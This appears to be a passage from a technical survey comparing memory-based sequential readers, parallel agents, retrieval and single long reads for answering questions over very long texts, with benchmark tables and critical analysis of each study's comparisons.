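| 3,200 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| 6,400 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 44.7 | 50.3 |

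On HotpotQA, ReMemR1's average lead is about 2 points up to 800 documents and 6 points beyond that, as one would expect if looking back repairs losses that build up over a long text. But its lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA doesn't grow with length, and Liang and colleagues didn't reproduce the HotpotQA pattern when they ran both systems. In their test, ReMemR1 was ahead by less than a point on average and behind by three points at the longest length.

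Shi and colleagues also tried a fixed rule for looking back, in which the 3-billion-parameter MemAgent searched its old memories at every step using the original question as the query. Accuracy fell in 9 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 7.9 points, but rose with 3,200 and 6,400 documents on both question sets. With a fixed query, the model can't search for a birth date once it has learned whose date it needs, and the text it retrieves may only distract it. MemAgent also apparently had no training in using retrieved memories, which may also have lowered its scores.

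ReMemR1 took 15% longer per question than MemAgent with 50 documents and 48% longer with 3,200. Shi and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible because the search takes less than two seconds with 6,400 documents and the stored memories take up less than a megabyte, but the model also has to write a query at every step.

### What old memories can't contain

Ji and colleagues object that looking back can only recover what the model saved earlier. MemAgent never recorded that Brian Doyle-Murray was Bill Murray's brother, so no search of its memories could have found his name. The bound on delayed relevance leads to the same conclusion. If the first chunk contains 100 random bits and the memory has room for 50, keeping a copy of that memory doesn't recover the other 50.

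Keeping old memories adds capacity when the evidence is spread over many chunks, because each chunk gets its own saved memory. With 5,000-token chunks and 1,024-token memories, the archive can hold up to about a fifth as many tokens as the text. But the model still chooses what goes into each memory before it has read the later chunks.

Ji and colleagues' other objection is that a model partway through a text can't tell whether it dropped a missing fact, hasn't reached it yet or will never find it. Searching old memories helps only if the model dropped the fact, and may otherwise bring back irrelevant text. In their tests with a late explanatory note, each text contained at most ten inserted facts, but ReMemR1 made many more searches than that.

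### Searching the source while reading

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfMem*, describe a sequential reader that searches the source text itself. It works as follows:

1. A program divides the text into chunks of 5,000 tokens for reading and shorter passages, such as paragraphs, for searching.
2. Before each chunk, the model looks only at the question and its memory. It either stops and answers, or writes a search query and chooses how many passages to fetch.
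3. The program uses BM25 to find matching passages anywhere in the text, including parts that the model hasn't reached. It returns up to 4,000 tokens.
4. The model writes a new memory based on the old one, the next chunk and the retrieved passages.

In the Varn Bridge example, the model could search for the bridge's designer before reading the register. It would then have the name Marta Oss when it reached the list of birthplaces, so it could pick out her entry.

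InfMem first learns to imitate successful runs by a larger model and then trains with reinforcement learning. Part of its reward encourages it to stop as soon as its memory is sufficient. That part is γ^(d−1), where γ is between 0 and 1 and d is the number of steps from the first sufficient memory to the stop.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter versions of InfMem and MemAgent were tested on inputs of about 30,000 to a million tokens. InfMem averaged 65.4 to MemAgent's 48.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 52.0 to 37.7 on MuSiQue, but scored a point lower on HotpotQA. Early stopping also made InfMem 3.9 times as fast as MemAgent on average across three model sizes.

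The comparison is uneven. InfMem could read up to 4,000 extra tokens at each step, its training included MuSiQue questions, and Wang and colleagues switched off MemAgent's optional reasoning. But training can't explain the whole advantage, since the untrained 7-billion-parameter InfMem also beat the untrained MemAgent, averaging 47.7 to 37.1 across four question sets. On a collection of shorter, denser texts, the untrained InfMem was 2.5 points behind.

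Finding the right text doesn't guarantee the model will use it. One question was which former lawyer had previously held Yuh-Line Niou's seat in the New York State Assembly. Before reinforcement learning, InfMem searched for earlier holders of the seat but wrote a memory about Frank Lautenberg, a senator from New Jersey. After training, it made similar searches and correctly recorded Sheldon Silver. BM25 can also miss a passage that describes the right fact in different words from the query.

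### Rereading with a narrower question

Ji and colleagues' MemReread doesn't search during the first reading. It waits until the end of the text, when a missing fact can no longer be waiting in a later chunk:

1. The model reads every chunk in document order, as MemAgent does, and ends with a main memory.
2. It decides whether this memory is sufficient. If so, it answers the question.
3. Otherwise, it writes a sub-question about the most important gap. A list of earlier sub-questions and answers helps it avoid repeating itself.
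4. It reads the whole text again with the sub-question and a separate, empty memory, then answers the sub-question.
5. It adds this answer to the main memory, discards the separate memory and returns to step 2.

If the Varn Bridge chunks arrive in the bad order, the model still has Marta Oss's name at the end of the first reading. It can then search for her birthplace, and on the second reading it will pick out the right line in the register. MemReread did something similar in the 64,000-token test where MemAgent answered 300 instead of 4117. It found the setting's alias on the first reading, searched for its value and found 4117 on the second.

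The main test used 128 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA at each of eight lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens. With models of 4 billion parameters, MemReread averaged 58.4%, ReMemR1 46.3% and MemAgent 44.6%. MemReread's advantage was smaller on HotpotQA, where it averaged 53.0%, compared with 52.4% for ReMemR1 and 47.5% for MemAgent.

Ji and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or replaced. The table shows average accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The untrained version's average was calculated from its scores at the eight lengths.

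| Version of MemReread | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system, up to three rereadings | 58.4% |
| Four copies of the text in a row, without sub-questions | 54.4% |
| One reading only | 47.1% |
| Full procedure without reinforcement learning | 44.6% |
| One reading, then retrieval in place of rereading | 34.5% |
| Retrieval in place of all reading | 25.7% |

Ji and colleagues conclude from the second row that repeated reading isn't enough without sub-questions. But reading four copies accounts for 7.3 of the 11.3 points that the full system gains over a single reading, so most of the benefit on these questions seems to come from seeing the text again, and the other four points from sub-questions.

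Accuracy was lower with retrieval after the first reading than with no second look. The prompt for updating the main memory tells the model to prefer new answers when they conflict with old ones. Accuracy may have fallen so far because wrong answers from poor searches overwrote correct facts.

How much rereading helps also depends on how well the model can identify what is missing. In a test without special training and with only one rereading, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.3%, up from 56.9% with MemAgent's procedure, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 75.0%, up from 70.4%. Qwen3-4B gained only 0.7 points.

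### The cost of extra passes

Each rereading takes about as long as the first reading. On a million tokens, MemReread took 158 seconds per question, compared with 44 for MemAgent. When Liang and colleagues counted tokens, MemReread used about three times as many as MemAgent, although the two models in their comparison differed in size.

Ji and colleagues trained MemReread to avoid unnecessary passes. When some runs on a question succeed and others fail, a successful run with p rereadings counts as

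A = e^(−p) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−p) over all the successful runs. If one run succeeds with one rereading and another with two, they count as 0.73 and 0.27. Failed runs get negative values with the same weighting, so a failed run that reread more gets a smaller penalty. When every run succeeds, those with fewer passes do better. When every run fails, those with more do.

The trained model adapted its rereading to some tasks. It averaged only 0.17 rereadings on RULER-QA, where the facts mostly come in a convenient order, but between 2.8 and 2.9 out of a possible three on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it saved very little time there.

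The faster version, MemReread-Flash, rereads only the one-eighth of chunks that BM25 ranks closest to the sub-question. It averaged 53.1% accuracy and took 59 seconds on a million tokens. Rereading half the chunks raised accuracy to 55.1% but was only 1.3 times as fast as rereading them all. An eighth of a million tokens is still 125,000, much more than a typical retrieval system gives a model, which may partly explain why Flash did so much better than the version with retrieval.

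Rereading selectively can also be cheaper than maintaining a memory. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) compared the two for agents whose source records are updated over time. With records of about 10,000 tokens, a memory filtered for the task cost 1.4 to 1.5 times as much per use as rereading only the relevant sources.

Extra passes don't help when the model misunderstands what it reads. In a sample of MemReread's failures, Ji and colleagues traced about 90% to misread chunks and 10% to problems with adding a new answer to the main memory.

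### Looking ahead before reading

Rereading repairs a loss after it has happened. Preview-Guided Memory, by Liang and colleagues, tries to prevent the loss by giving the model some idea of what is coming:

1. The model writes a short preview of each chunk's topics without seeing the question. The previews don't depend on one another, so it can write them all in parallel.
2. A program groups the previews of neighbouring chunks into pages.
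3. A trained selector sees the question and one page at a time, and chooses which chunks to read in full.
4. The model reads those chunks in document order. For each one, it sees the question, its memory and the relevant page of previews, and either updates the memory or leaves it unchanged.
5. It answers from the final memory.

The prompt tells the model to use previews only for navigation and to take facts from the chunks. A preview can therefore lead the model to keep a birth date it finds in a chunk, but can't supply the date itself.

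The proof that a preview can remove all the loss from delayed relevance assumes that the preview contains the clue and is on the same page as the chunk with the fact. Real previews are less precise. In the Hunter Davies example, the page at chunk 16 listed the later entry about the film but didn't name the author. For the Varn Bridge, a preview such as "bridges and their designers" would suggest that engineers' birthplaces are worth keeping, but not which engineer's birthplace is needed.

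The selector first learns from labels that mark the supporting facts, then from the answers its selections lead to. Its reward includes a bonus for skipping text, but only when the final answer is correct. Liang and colleagues chose the weights so that a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one, however much text the selector skips.

One experiment tested the effect of previews alone by keeping the model and the selected chunks fixed. Average accuracy on HotpotQA was 78.75% with previews and 76.09% without them, a gain of 2.66 points, or 17 more correct answers out of 640. Previews also added 2.8 points when BM25 chose the chunks and 1.9 points when embeddings did.

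These gains may partly reflect training, because the model had learned to read with previews and then had to read without them. Liang and colleagues also trained a reader without previews and had it read every chunk. It averaged 73.9%, about one point below the 75.0% for the preview-guided version that read every chunk.

Selection made a larger difference on HotpotQA, raising average accuracy by 3.75 points over reading every chunk. Almost all of the gain came from the two longest inputs. The selector kept 44 to 46% of the text at the two lengths where the researchers reported this figure. At 112,000 tokens, the trained selector scored 81.3%, while a random selection of about the same size scored 43.9%. On LongBench v2, which has many kinds of text and 503 questions, reading selected chunks produced only one more correct answer than reading every chunk.

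On HotpotQA, the whole procedure used 44% fewer tokens than reading every chunk with previews, but 29% more than MemAgent. The previews don't depend on the question, so the system can reuse them. With ten questions about the same document, it used 7 to 27% fewer tokens per question than MemAgent.

*MemDuet* (2026) describes a related system that uses two models. A small model scans all the chunks in parallel and learns to pick those likely to lead to useful updates. A large model then decides whether each candidate justifies updating the current memory. The large model could still reject a chunk of latent evidence if the memory doesn't yet contain the clue.

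### Storage, passes and dependence on order

The methods differ in what they must keep besides the current memory and in how they can recover a fact the model read but didn't record.

| Method | What it must keep | Passes through the text | Recovering an unrecorded fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | Source text | Two or more | Possible if the clue survives the first pass |
| ReMemR1 | All earlier memories | One | Impossible unless the text repeats it |
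| InfMem | Source text and a search index | At most one, plus searches | Possible if a search finds it |
| MemReread | Source text | One to four | Possible with the right sub-question |
| MemReread-Flash | Source text | One, plus up to three eighths | Possible if the right chunk ranks high enough |
| Preview-Guided Memory | Source text and previews | One skim, then a partial reading | No second chance, but less likely to be needed |

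Keeping the source text is easy when it is a file on a disk, but it can be a problem when the text is a continuous stream that the system isn't allowed to store. ReMemR1 avoids this problem because it needs only its own notes. Preview-Guided Memory needs the complete text before detailed reading starts, and Liang and colleagues leave growing texts for future work.

Rereading comes closest to removing dependence on order. Suppose a question requires a chain of k facts, each containing the clue to the next. If the model always recognises the next fact once it has the clue, and never loses what it has found, it needs one pass in the best order and k in the worst, so k passes are enough for any order. MemReread's limit of four readings would then be enough for any chain of up to four facts.

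Some questions need a large memory even when order no longer matters. For example, doubling the number of passes over two long lists at best halves the memory needed to compare them, so a few extra passes would not make the comparison fit in a very small memory.

Real models also misread chunks and ask poor sub-questions, so the theoretical result doesn't show that MemReread is independent of order in practice. Ji and colleagues' test can't show this either, because its explanatory note always comes late. In the *PARSER* experiment, which compared different orders, ReMemR1 did much worse when the evidence ran against the order of the reasoning, so looking back had not removed its dependence on order. InfMem can search ahead and Preview-Guided Memory can skim ahead, which should make both less sensitive to order, but their published tests don't compare different orders of the same chunks.

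## Is sequential reading better than parallel reading, retrieval or one long read?

Rereading, looking back and previewing are all meant to make a sequential reader depend less on order. Other designs avoid most of that dependence by reading the chunks in separate, independent model calls, reading the whole text in one call, or using a search system to pick out a few passages. Sequential readers have their clearest advantage on multi-hop questions about very long texts. On several other tasks they do no better than the alternatives, and on some they do much worse.

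### Reading the chunks independently

In a parallel design, each worker reads one chunk without seeing the other workers' notes, and a manager answers from all the notes together:

S_i = F(x_i, q)

answer = G(S_1, …, S_N, q)

Here S_i is the note on chunk i. No note depends on another, so the workers can all run at once, and reordering the chunks doesn't change the content of the notes. The manager still reads the notes in some order, so position effects can remain.

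The drawback is that every worker, like the first worker in a chain, reads its chunk without notes from the others. In the Varn Bridge example, the worker that reads the register has no information that Marta Oss designed the bridge, whatever order the chunks are in. If its note has room for all four birthplaces, the manager can still pick out the right one, Tervik. If the note has room for only two, Tervik may be left out. A chain has this problem only when the register comes before the chapter on bridges.

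Zhang and colleagues compared Chain-of-Agents with two parallel baselines. In the voting version, each worker answers from its own chunk and the most common answer is chosen. In the hierarchical version, each worker decides whether its chunk contains anything useful and, if so, writes a note for the manager. The comparison also includes a single call that receives only as much of the start of the text as fits in its 8,000-token window. All four methods used text-bison.

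| Dataset | Start of text only | Voting | Hierarchical | Chain-of-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.57 | 42.96 | 50.62 | 53.62 |
| MuSiQue | 26.87 | 26.66 | 29.40 | 37.09 |
| NarrativeQA | 11.96 | 11.27 | 17.04 | 25.26 |
| Qasper | 26.56 | 26.78 | 31.39 | 37.17 |
| QuALITY | 61.86 | 59.30 | 64.20 | 65.42 |
| QMSum | 15.45 | 9.42 | 15.19 | 16.77 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 20.60 | 25.38 | 16.54 | 26.11 |
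| RepoBench-P | 56.30 | 33.66 | 27.96 | 58.25 |

Chain-of-Agents scored highest on all eight datasets. On six of them, voting did worse than reading only the start of the text. When one chunk contains the answer, the workers with the other chunks can outvote the one that found it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the chain's lead to communication, since a worker can't answer the second step of a question when only another worker has the answer to the first. The 7.7-point lead over the hierarchical version on MuSiQue fits this explanation, but the 5.8-point lead on Qasper doesn't. At most 12% of the Qasper texts had more than one chunk, so communication could explain that lead only if the chain was about 48 points ahead on those texts. Something else in the hierarchical version probably lowered its scores, perhaps the workers' initial decision about whether a chunk is useful. Part of the MuSiQue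 gap may have the same cause.

### Letting parallel readers exchange notes

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Tree of Agents*, let parallel readers learn from one another and then try several reading orders:

1. A program splits the text into five chunks. One agent reads each chunk and writes down its evidence and an answer.
2. Each agent sees the others' evidence and answers, and chooses which of their chunks it wants to read in full.
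3. It reads the chosen chunks in every possible order, updating its notes after each one. If it judges a chunk useless, it abandons that order.
4. Each agent answers from the notes of its longest completed sequence, and the agents vote.

An agent that asks for three chunks has six possible orders, and one that asks for all four has 24. To save work, the program stores the notes after each partial sequence and reuses them when another order begins with that sequence.

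In one printed run, five agents answer a question about how three murder victims in a detective story are connected. After the first step, three agents choose C, one chooses D and one chooses A, so a vote then would give C. The first agent next asks for chunks 3, 4 and 5. It finds chunk 3 useful when it has read chunk 5 and then chunk 4, but useless when it reads chunk 3 first, after only one of the other two, or after 4 and then 5. In the end, all five agents choose A. Trying several orders may have helped the first agent, but the other four each read only one extra chunk. Three of them read chunk 5, which belonged to the agent that had chosen A from the start, so the exchange of notes could explain most of the agreement.

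The main tests used 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two sets about novels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | DetectiveQA, Llama 3.1 8B | NovelQA, Llama 3.1 8B | DetectiveQA, DeepSeek-V3 | NovelQA, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Agents, 4,000-token chunks | 25.3 | 26.3 | 31.0 | 48.0 |
| Chain-of-Agents, 16,000-token chunks | 45.0 | 41.0 | – | – |
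| Voting | 33.0 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| Tree of Agents | 54.3 | 45.0 | 57.3 | 47.3 |

With Llama, the chain gained 15 to 20 points from larger chunks, so the comparison with 4,000-token chunks greatly overstates the advantage of Tree of Agents. Its remaining leads of 9 and 4 points are uncertain, because a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. Tree of Agents also used five agents, which did better on these same questions than three or seven. On NovelQA, five agents scored 45%, compared with 25% for three and 28% for seven.

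Voting lost to the chain on every dataset in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but here it beat the 4,000-token chain in three of the four columns. One likely reason is that this version ignored agents that reported finding no answer, so they couldn't outvote an agent with evidence.

Tree of Agents used between 1.25 and 2.3 times as many tokens as the 4,000-token chain. Storing notes and abandoning unpromising orders cut its token use by 59% with DeepSeek-V3 on NovelQA, but by only 5% with Llama. The experiments don't include a version in which each agent reads its chosen chunks in a single order, so they can't show whether the extra orders justify the tokens they use.

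### Three sources of loss

Whether splitting a text pays off depends on what it breaks and what it makes easier. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the loss in a parallel system into three parts:

- **Task noise** is the loss that would remain even if the workers wrote the best possible notes and an ideal manager combined them.
- **Aggregator noise** is the further loss when a real manager replaces the ideal one.
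- **Model noise** is the further loss when real workers' notes replace the best possible ones.

Each part corresponds to a ratio between two scores, and the ratios multiply:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

where ρ is the share of the ideal score that the system achieves. Suppose an ideal manager with ideal notes would score 90% of the maximum, a real manager with the same notes 81%, and the complete real system 64.8%. The three ratios are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Taking L = −ln ρ as the loss turns the product into a sum, here 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.434.

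The equation is true by definition because the intermediate scores cancel. It can't show which loss is largest in a given system, since nobody has the ideal notes or the ideal manager. Xu and colleagues therefore vary the chunk size and compare the results with a single read.

They also prove that splitting gives a lower loss than a single read on sufficiently long inputs under two conditions. The loss from a single read must grow faster than linearly with length, and the loss per chunk, including the loss from combining the notes, must stay below a fixed limit. For example, if a single read of n chunks has a loss of 0.01n² and a split read has a loss of 0.1n, the two are equal at ten chunks, and splitting is better beyond that.

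At the crossover in this example, both methods have a loss of 1, so each keeps only 37% of the ideal score. With 20 chunks, the split read keeps 14% and the single read 2%. Splitting can therefore score higher even when both methods perform poorly. The first condition also can't hold indefinitely on multiple-choice questions with four options, because guessing keeps the loss below ln 4, or about 1.39.

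The condition held for some models and tasks in the experiments. When Llama 3.1 70B had to find the value paired with a given key, its accuracy fell from 91% at 64,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000, so its loss grew twentyfold as the length doubled. GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the kth largest or smallest number in a list fell from 54% to 33% over the same range, so its loss grew by a factor of 1.8, slightly less than the length did.

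### Where splitting helped

The table compares three ways of handling 128,000-token inputs. For split reading, it gives the lowest and highest scores across chunk sizes from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. For retrieval, it gives the higher of the BM25 and embedding scores. All scores are out of 100, but the metric varies between tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o mini: one read | Split | Retrieval | Llama 70B: one read | Split | Retrieval |
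|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a paired value | 60 | 98–100 | 79 | 15 | 91–100 | 81 |
| Find the kth number | 11 | 45–55 | – | 9 | 39–57 | – |
| Questions from InfiniteBench | 23 | 22–42 | 19 | 56 | 41–63 | 38 |
| Questions from LongBench v2 | 31 | 33–48 | 27 | 23 | 15–46 | 26 |
| Summaries | 13 | 8–15 | 13 | 19 | 16–28 | 15 |
| Name a masked character | 19 | 12–18 | 13 | 18 | 4–17 | 14 |

Splitting helped most with lists. A planning call adapted the instructions to the split, so a request for the second-smallest number became a request for the two smallest numbers in each chunk. The manager could then find the answer by comparing those pairs. Like counts and maximums, which a reader can track in any order, this task needs only a small record from each chunk. With the best chunk size, GPT-4o mini scored 55%, while the stronger GPT-4o scored 33% in one read.

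Splitting never helped in the character task, where a model has to work out who a masked speaker is from conversations throughout a script. Any one chunk may contain too little information about the character, and Llama did better as the chunks grew. For the question and summary tasks, the result depended heavily on chunk size, and picking the best size after the test overstates how well splitting works. Xu and colleagues found that trying each size on five or ten documents usually led to a good choice.

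Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens didn't help consistently. With 16,000-token chunks, Llama's score on the InfiniteBench questions fell from 63 to 54 when the chunks overlapped. So facts split between chunks are probably not the main difficulty.

The analysis covers parallel workers, and the tradeoff is different for a chain. Later workers in a chain can use earlier notes, which should reduce task noise on multi-hop questions, but each rewrite of the memory can lose information. Larger chunks require fewer rewrites but make each read harder. In the *Tree of Agents* experiments, the chain's accuracy on DetectiveQA was 25% with 4,000-token chunks, 34% with 8,000, 45% with 16,000 and 40% with 32,000. The rise from 25% to 45% is too large to be chance, though the drop to 40% could be.

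### One long read in 2024 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Chain-of-Agents, compared it with single reads by three Claude 3 models, which could take in 200,000 tokens. On NarrativeQA, Claude 3 Opus scored 6.56 in one read and 23.96 as a chain with an 8,000-token window. On BookSum, a set of book summaries, it scored 14.00 in one read and 17.47 as a chain.

The NarrativeQA scores may partly reflect the length of the answers. Text-bison, an older model that saw only the first 8,000 tokens of each book, scored 11.96 on the same questions, nearly twice as much as Opus, which saw up to 200,000. Opus may have lost word-overlap points by giving long replies. If the chain's manager gave shorter ones, that accounts for some of the chain's 17-point lead.

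In a more recent comparison, Ji and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, against 4-billion-parameter systems on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among 128 questions at each length.

| Input length, in tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one read | MemAgent, 4B | MemReread, 4B | Retrieval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 43.8 |
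| 16,000 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 71.1 | 41.4 |
| 32,000 | 70.3 | 43.8 | 59.4 | 36.7 |
| 64,000 | 64.8 | 39.1 | 64.1 | 44.5 |
| 128,000 | 53.1 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 31.3 |
| 256,000 | 57.0 | 39.1 | 55.5 | 32.8 |
| 512,000 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 29.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 45.3 | 28.9 |

DeepSeek's accuracy fell by almost two thirds between the shortest and longest inputs. Up to 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek and the rereading system mostly scored too close together to tell which was better, though DeepSeek was clearly better in one case. At a million tokens, the rereading system was 19.5 points ahead, more than three standard errors. MemAgent, which reads the text once, overtook DeepSeek only at a million tokens.

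This is strong evidence that a small sequential reader can beat a very large model on extremely long inputs. It doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from reading in chunks, because Ji and colleagues trained the small models on similar multi-hop questions over Wikipedia. A direct test would have DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the same texts in chunks.

Not every recent model declines so steeply on every task. On GraphWalks, the link-following test, Claude Mythos 5 lost only about 12 points when the maximum input grew from 256,000 tokens to a million. GraphWalks is a different task from 2WikiMultiHopQA, so this result doesn't show how the model would do on the latter, but it is a reason not to assume that DeepSeek's decline is typical of the strongest models.

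### Retrieval on multi-hop questions

Retrieval takes much less compute than reading everything, but it can miss a passage that doesn't resemble the question. A search for the birthplace of the Varn Bridge's designer may find the passage about the bridge but miss the register. Zhang and colleagues compared Chain-of-Agents with a system that filled the model's context window with the best-matching 300-word passages. Chain-of-Agents did better on all eight datasets with each of three models.

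With text-bison, sequential reading led retrieval by only 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 3.3 on MuSiQue, compared with 11.1 on NarrativeQA. HotpotQA inputs averaged about 10,600 words, so the retrieved passages could cover roughly half the text. NarrativeQA inputs averaged about 72,000 words, so the same window could cover only about a twelfth. The results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the two multi-hop datasets, are therefore little evidence of how well retrieval works when it has to leave out nearly all of the text.

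Liang and colleagues tested much longer inputs. They averaged HotpotQA scores over lengths from 28,000 to 896,000 tokens and reported token counts relative to a single read by a 7-billion-parameter model with a million-token window.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens used on HotpotQA | LongBench v2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One read, 7B | 30.8% | 1.00 | 30.4% |
| BM25 retrieval, 7B | 23.0% | 0.02 | 28.2% |
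| Embedding retrieval, 7B | 31.1% | 0.02 | 30.0% |
| MemAgent, 7B | 75.8% | 0.82 | 29.0% |
| ReMemR1, 7B | 76.7% | 1.13 | 26.0% |
| InfMem, 4B | 68.4% | 0.36 | 29.2% |
| MemReread, 4B | 44.7% | 2.45 | 28.6% |
| BM25 selection, then sequential reading with previews, 7B | 72.7% | 1.00 | – |
| Preview-Guided Memory, selected chunks, 7B | 78.8% | 1.05 | 34.8% |

MemAgent's token count is lower than that of a single read, which is surprising because MemAgent reads the whole text and also rereads its memory at every step. The counts are therefore safer for comparing the memory systems with one another than with a single read.

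On HotpotQA, the trained sequential readers score far higher than both retrieval and one long read, but training explains a good deal of the difference. At 28,000 tokens, where a single read is easy, MemAgent scored 79.7% and the single read scored 50.8%. At 896,000 tokens, the scores were 75.0% and 14.8%. Almost half of the 60-point gap at the longest length was already present at the shortest.

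Retrieval also hurts accuracy less than the BM25 row suggests. Accuracy rose from 23.0% to 72.7% when BM25 chose about as much text as the trained selector and a trained reader went through it in sequence. The original score was low largely because an untrained model received very little text. InfMem combines retrieval with sequential reading, and it used less than half as many tokens as MemAgent but scored about seven points lower.

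The advantage disappears on the more varied questions of LongBench v2. Apart from Preview-Guided Memory, every system in the table scored between 26% and 30.4%, not far above guessing. The margin of error is about four points, which is too large to tell most of them apart. Training the sequential readers on Wikipedia questions seems to have helped them little on these tasks.

### Questions that span hundreds of documents

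A small memory is a more serious limitation when an answer needs many facts. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *Dracula*, where the question is how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there. The novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings by people who each know only part of the story. The captain of the *Demeter* records that his crew are disappearing and have seen a tall, thin man on board, but he doesn't know who the man is. Another character's diary later describes the vampire in similar words.

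MemAgent read about the missing sailors before it could connect them with Dracula, and their deaths gradually disappeared from its memory. This is another case of latent evidence, but here MemAgent had to remember nine deaths from the ship alone. A different order would have helped, because a reader that already had Dracula's description in memory could have recognised him in the ship's log.

The proposed system, R3Con, removes most of this dependence on order. It summarises what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others. The second time, it reads the ship's log with notes from the rest of the novel, both before and after the log. R3Con then organises the information into a table or another suitable structure, and a model answers the question by writing code to search it. R3Con found all 13 victims. However, the summaries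 have to fit in a single prompt, so a large enough collection will exceed the limit.

The main tests used CorpusQA, whose questions require combining information from hundreds of documents, and Loong, which asks about collections of academic papers, financial reports and legal cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

| System | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
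| R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| StructRAG, which picks a structure for each question | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| ReadAgent, which writes short page summaries and then looks up pages | 37.2 | 24.5 |
| CodeAgent, which searches the documents with code | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| HippoRAG2, which retrieves from a graph of facts | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| MemAgent | 7.9 | 13.6 |

MemAgent's scores on Loong varied widely with the type of question. It scored 42% on questions that required locating one piece of evidence, 35% on those that required a comparison, and below 1% on those that required grouping evidence or following a chain of reasoning. Its memory of about 1,000 tokens may be too small for some of these questions. It also used its own 14-billion-parameter model, while the other systems in the table used a newer 35-billion-parameter one, so the reading method isn't the only difference.

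R3Con's advantage came mainly from the summaries. Removing them lowered its CorpusQA score by 18 points, compared with 7 for removing the structured data.

Theologitis and colleagues also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a folder of the CorpusQA documents. With Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 70%, almost the same as R3Con, but the test cost $1,625, compared with $439 for R3Con. Claude Code opens and searches files as it needs them, so this isn't a test of one long read. The result shows that a strong model can handle such questions without a special memory design.

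### Keeping the original text

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for leaving the text as it is, in assistants that have to remember long conversations. Many such systems extract facts, write summaries or build graphs before they receive any question. The much simpler alternative, RAW-RAG, cuts the conversation into 256-token passages, finds the 128 whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and has a second model choose the best 15.

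RAW-RAG scored higher than the other memory systems in six of seven settings, though in three of them it led by less than a point. On one benchmark, its score fell from 48.3% to 28.7% when the researchers searched extracted facts instead of the original passages, and to 42.5% when they added summaries. These results show how much information can be lost when a system writes its memory without the question. Chain-of-Agents has an advantage over most of these systems because its workers are given the question before they write, so the results don't show that retrieval would beat a chain.

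Retrieval also has trouble with facts that depend on one another. The MEME benchmark tests models on information that changes during a conversation, including changes that affect other facts. The table shows average accuracy when the model receives only the necessary messages, the whole conversation, or the passages that RAW-RAG retrieves.

| Input | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
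| Necessary messages, in time order | 50.5% | 85.5% |
| Whole conversation | 29.3% | 63.2% |
| Retrieved passages | 39.3% | 43.2% |

Retrieval was 10 points better than reading everything with GPT-4o mini, but 20 points worse with the newer DeepSeek model. Stronger models gain more from having all the evidence, so results with older models can make retrieval look better than it would be today.

The difference was largest when one change had consequences for other facts. DeepSeek answered 82% of these questions correctly when given the necessary messages, 48% when given the whole conversation, and 4% when given retrieved passages. A message that matters only through a chain of consequences may have little in common with the question, like the register in the bridge example.

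### Why the rankings conflict

MemReread was the best of the small systems in Ji and colleagues' tests and one of the weakest memory systems in Liang and colleagues' comparison. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups compared it with systems that used different models. Ji and colleagues compared memory systems of the same size, and with 4 billion parameters, MemReread averaged 53.0% on HotpotQA and MemAgent 47.5%. Liang and colleagues measured 44.7% for the 4-billion-parameter MemReread, which isn't far from its original score, but they compared it with a separately trained 7-billion-parameter MemAgent that scored 75.8%.

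Model size can't be the whole explanation, because InfMem, with 4 billion parameters, scored 68.4% in the same comparison. Ji and colleagues found that MemReread did better overall than InfMem at this size, but they used question sets outside the training data. Differences in training may matter more on HotpotQA than the choice between searching and rereading.

MemAgent and ReadAgent show an even larger reversal. MemAgent scored 75.8% to ReadAgent's 21.4% on Liang and colleagues' HotpotQA test, but 7.9% to ReadAgent's 37.2% on CorpusQA. Keeping a few facts through a lot of irrelevant text helps on the first test, and MemAgent was trained to do this. The second test needs many facts at once, and ReadAgent can go back to the original pages for them. ReadAgent also used a 7-billion-parameter model in the first test and a 35-billion-parameter model in the second, so neither comparison isolates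 the effect of the reading method.

The input's format can also affect how systems rank. *TreeAgent* (2026) tested MemAgent, ReMemR1, InfMem and MemReread on data with a hierarchy of records, from 8,000 to a million tokens. Using the hierarchy instead of reading the data as flat text raised the average score by 6.4 points for MemReread and 5.7 for InfMem, but by only 1.6 for ReMemR1 and 0.9 for MemAgent. Because the gains are so uneven, two systems with similar scores could change order depending on whether the test preserves the documents' structure.
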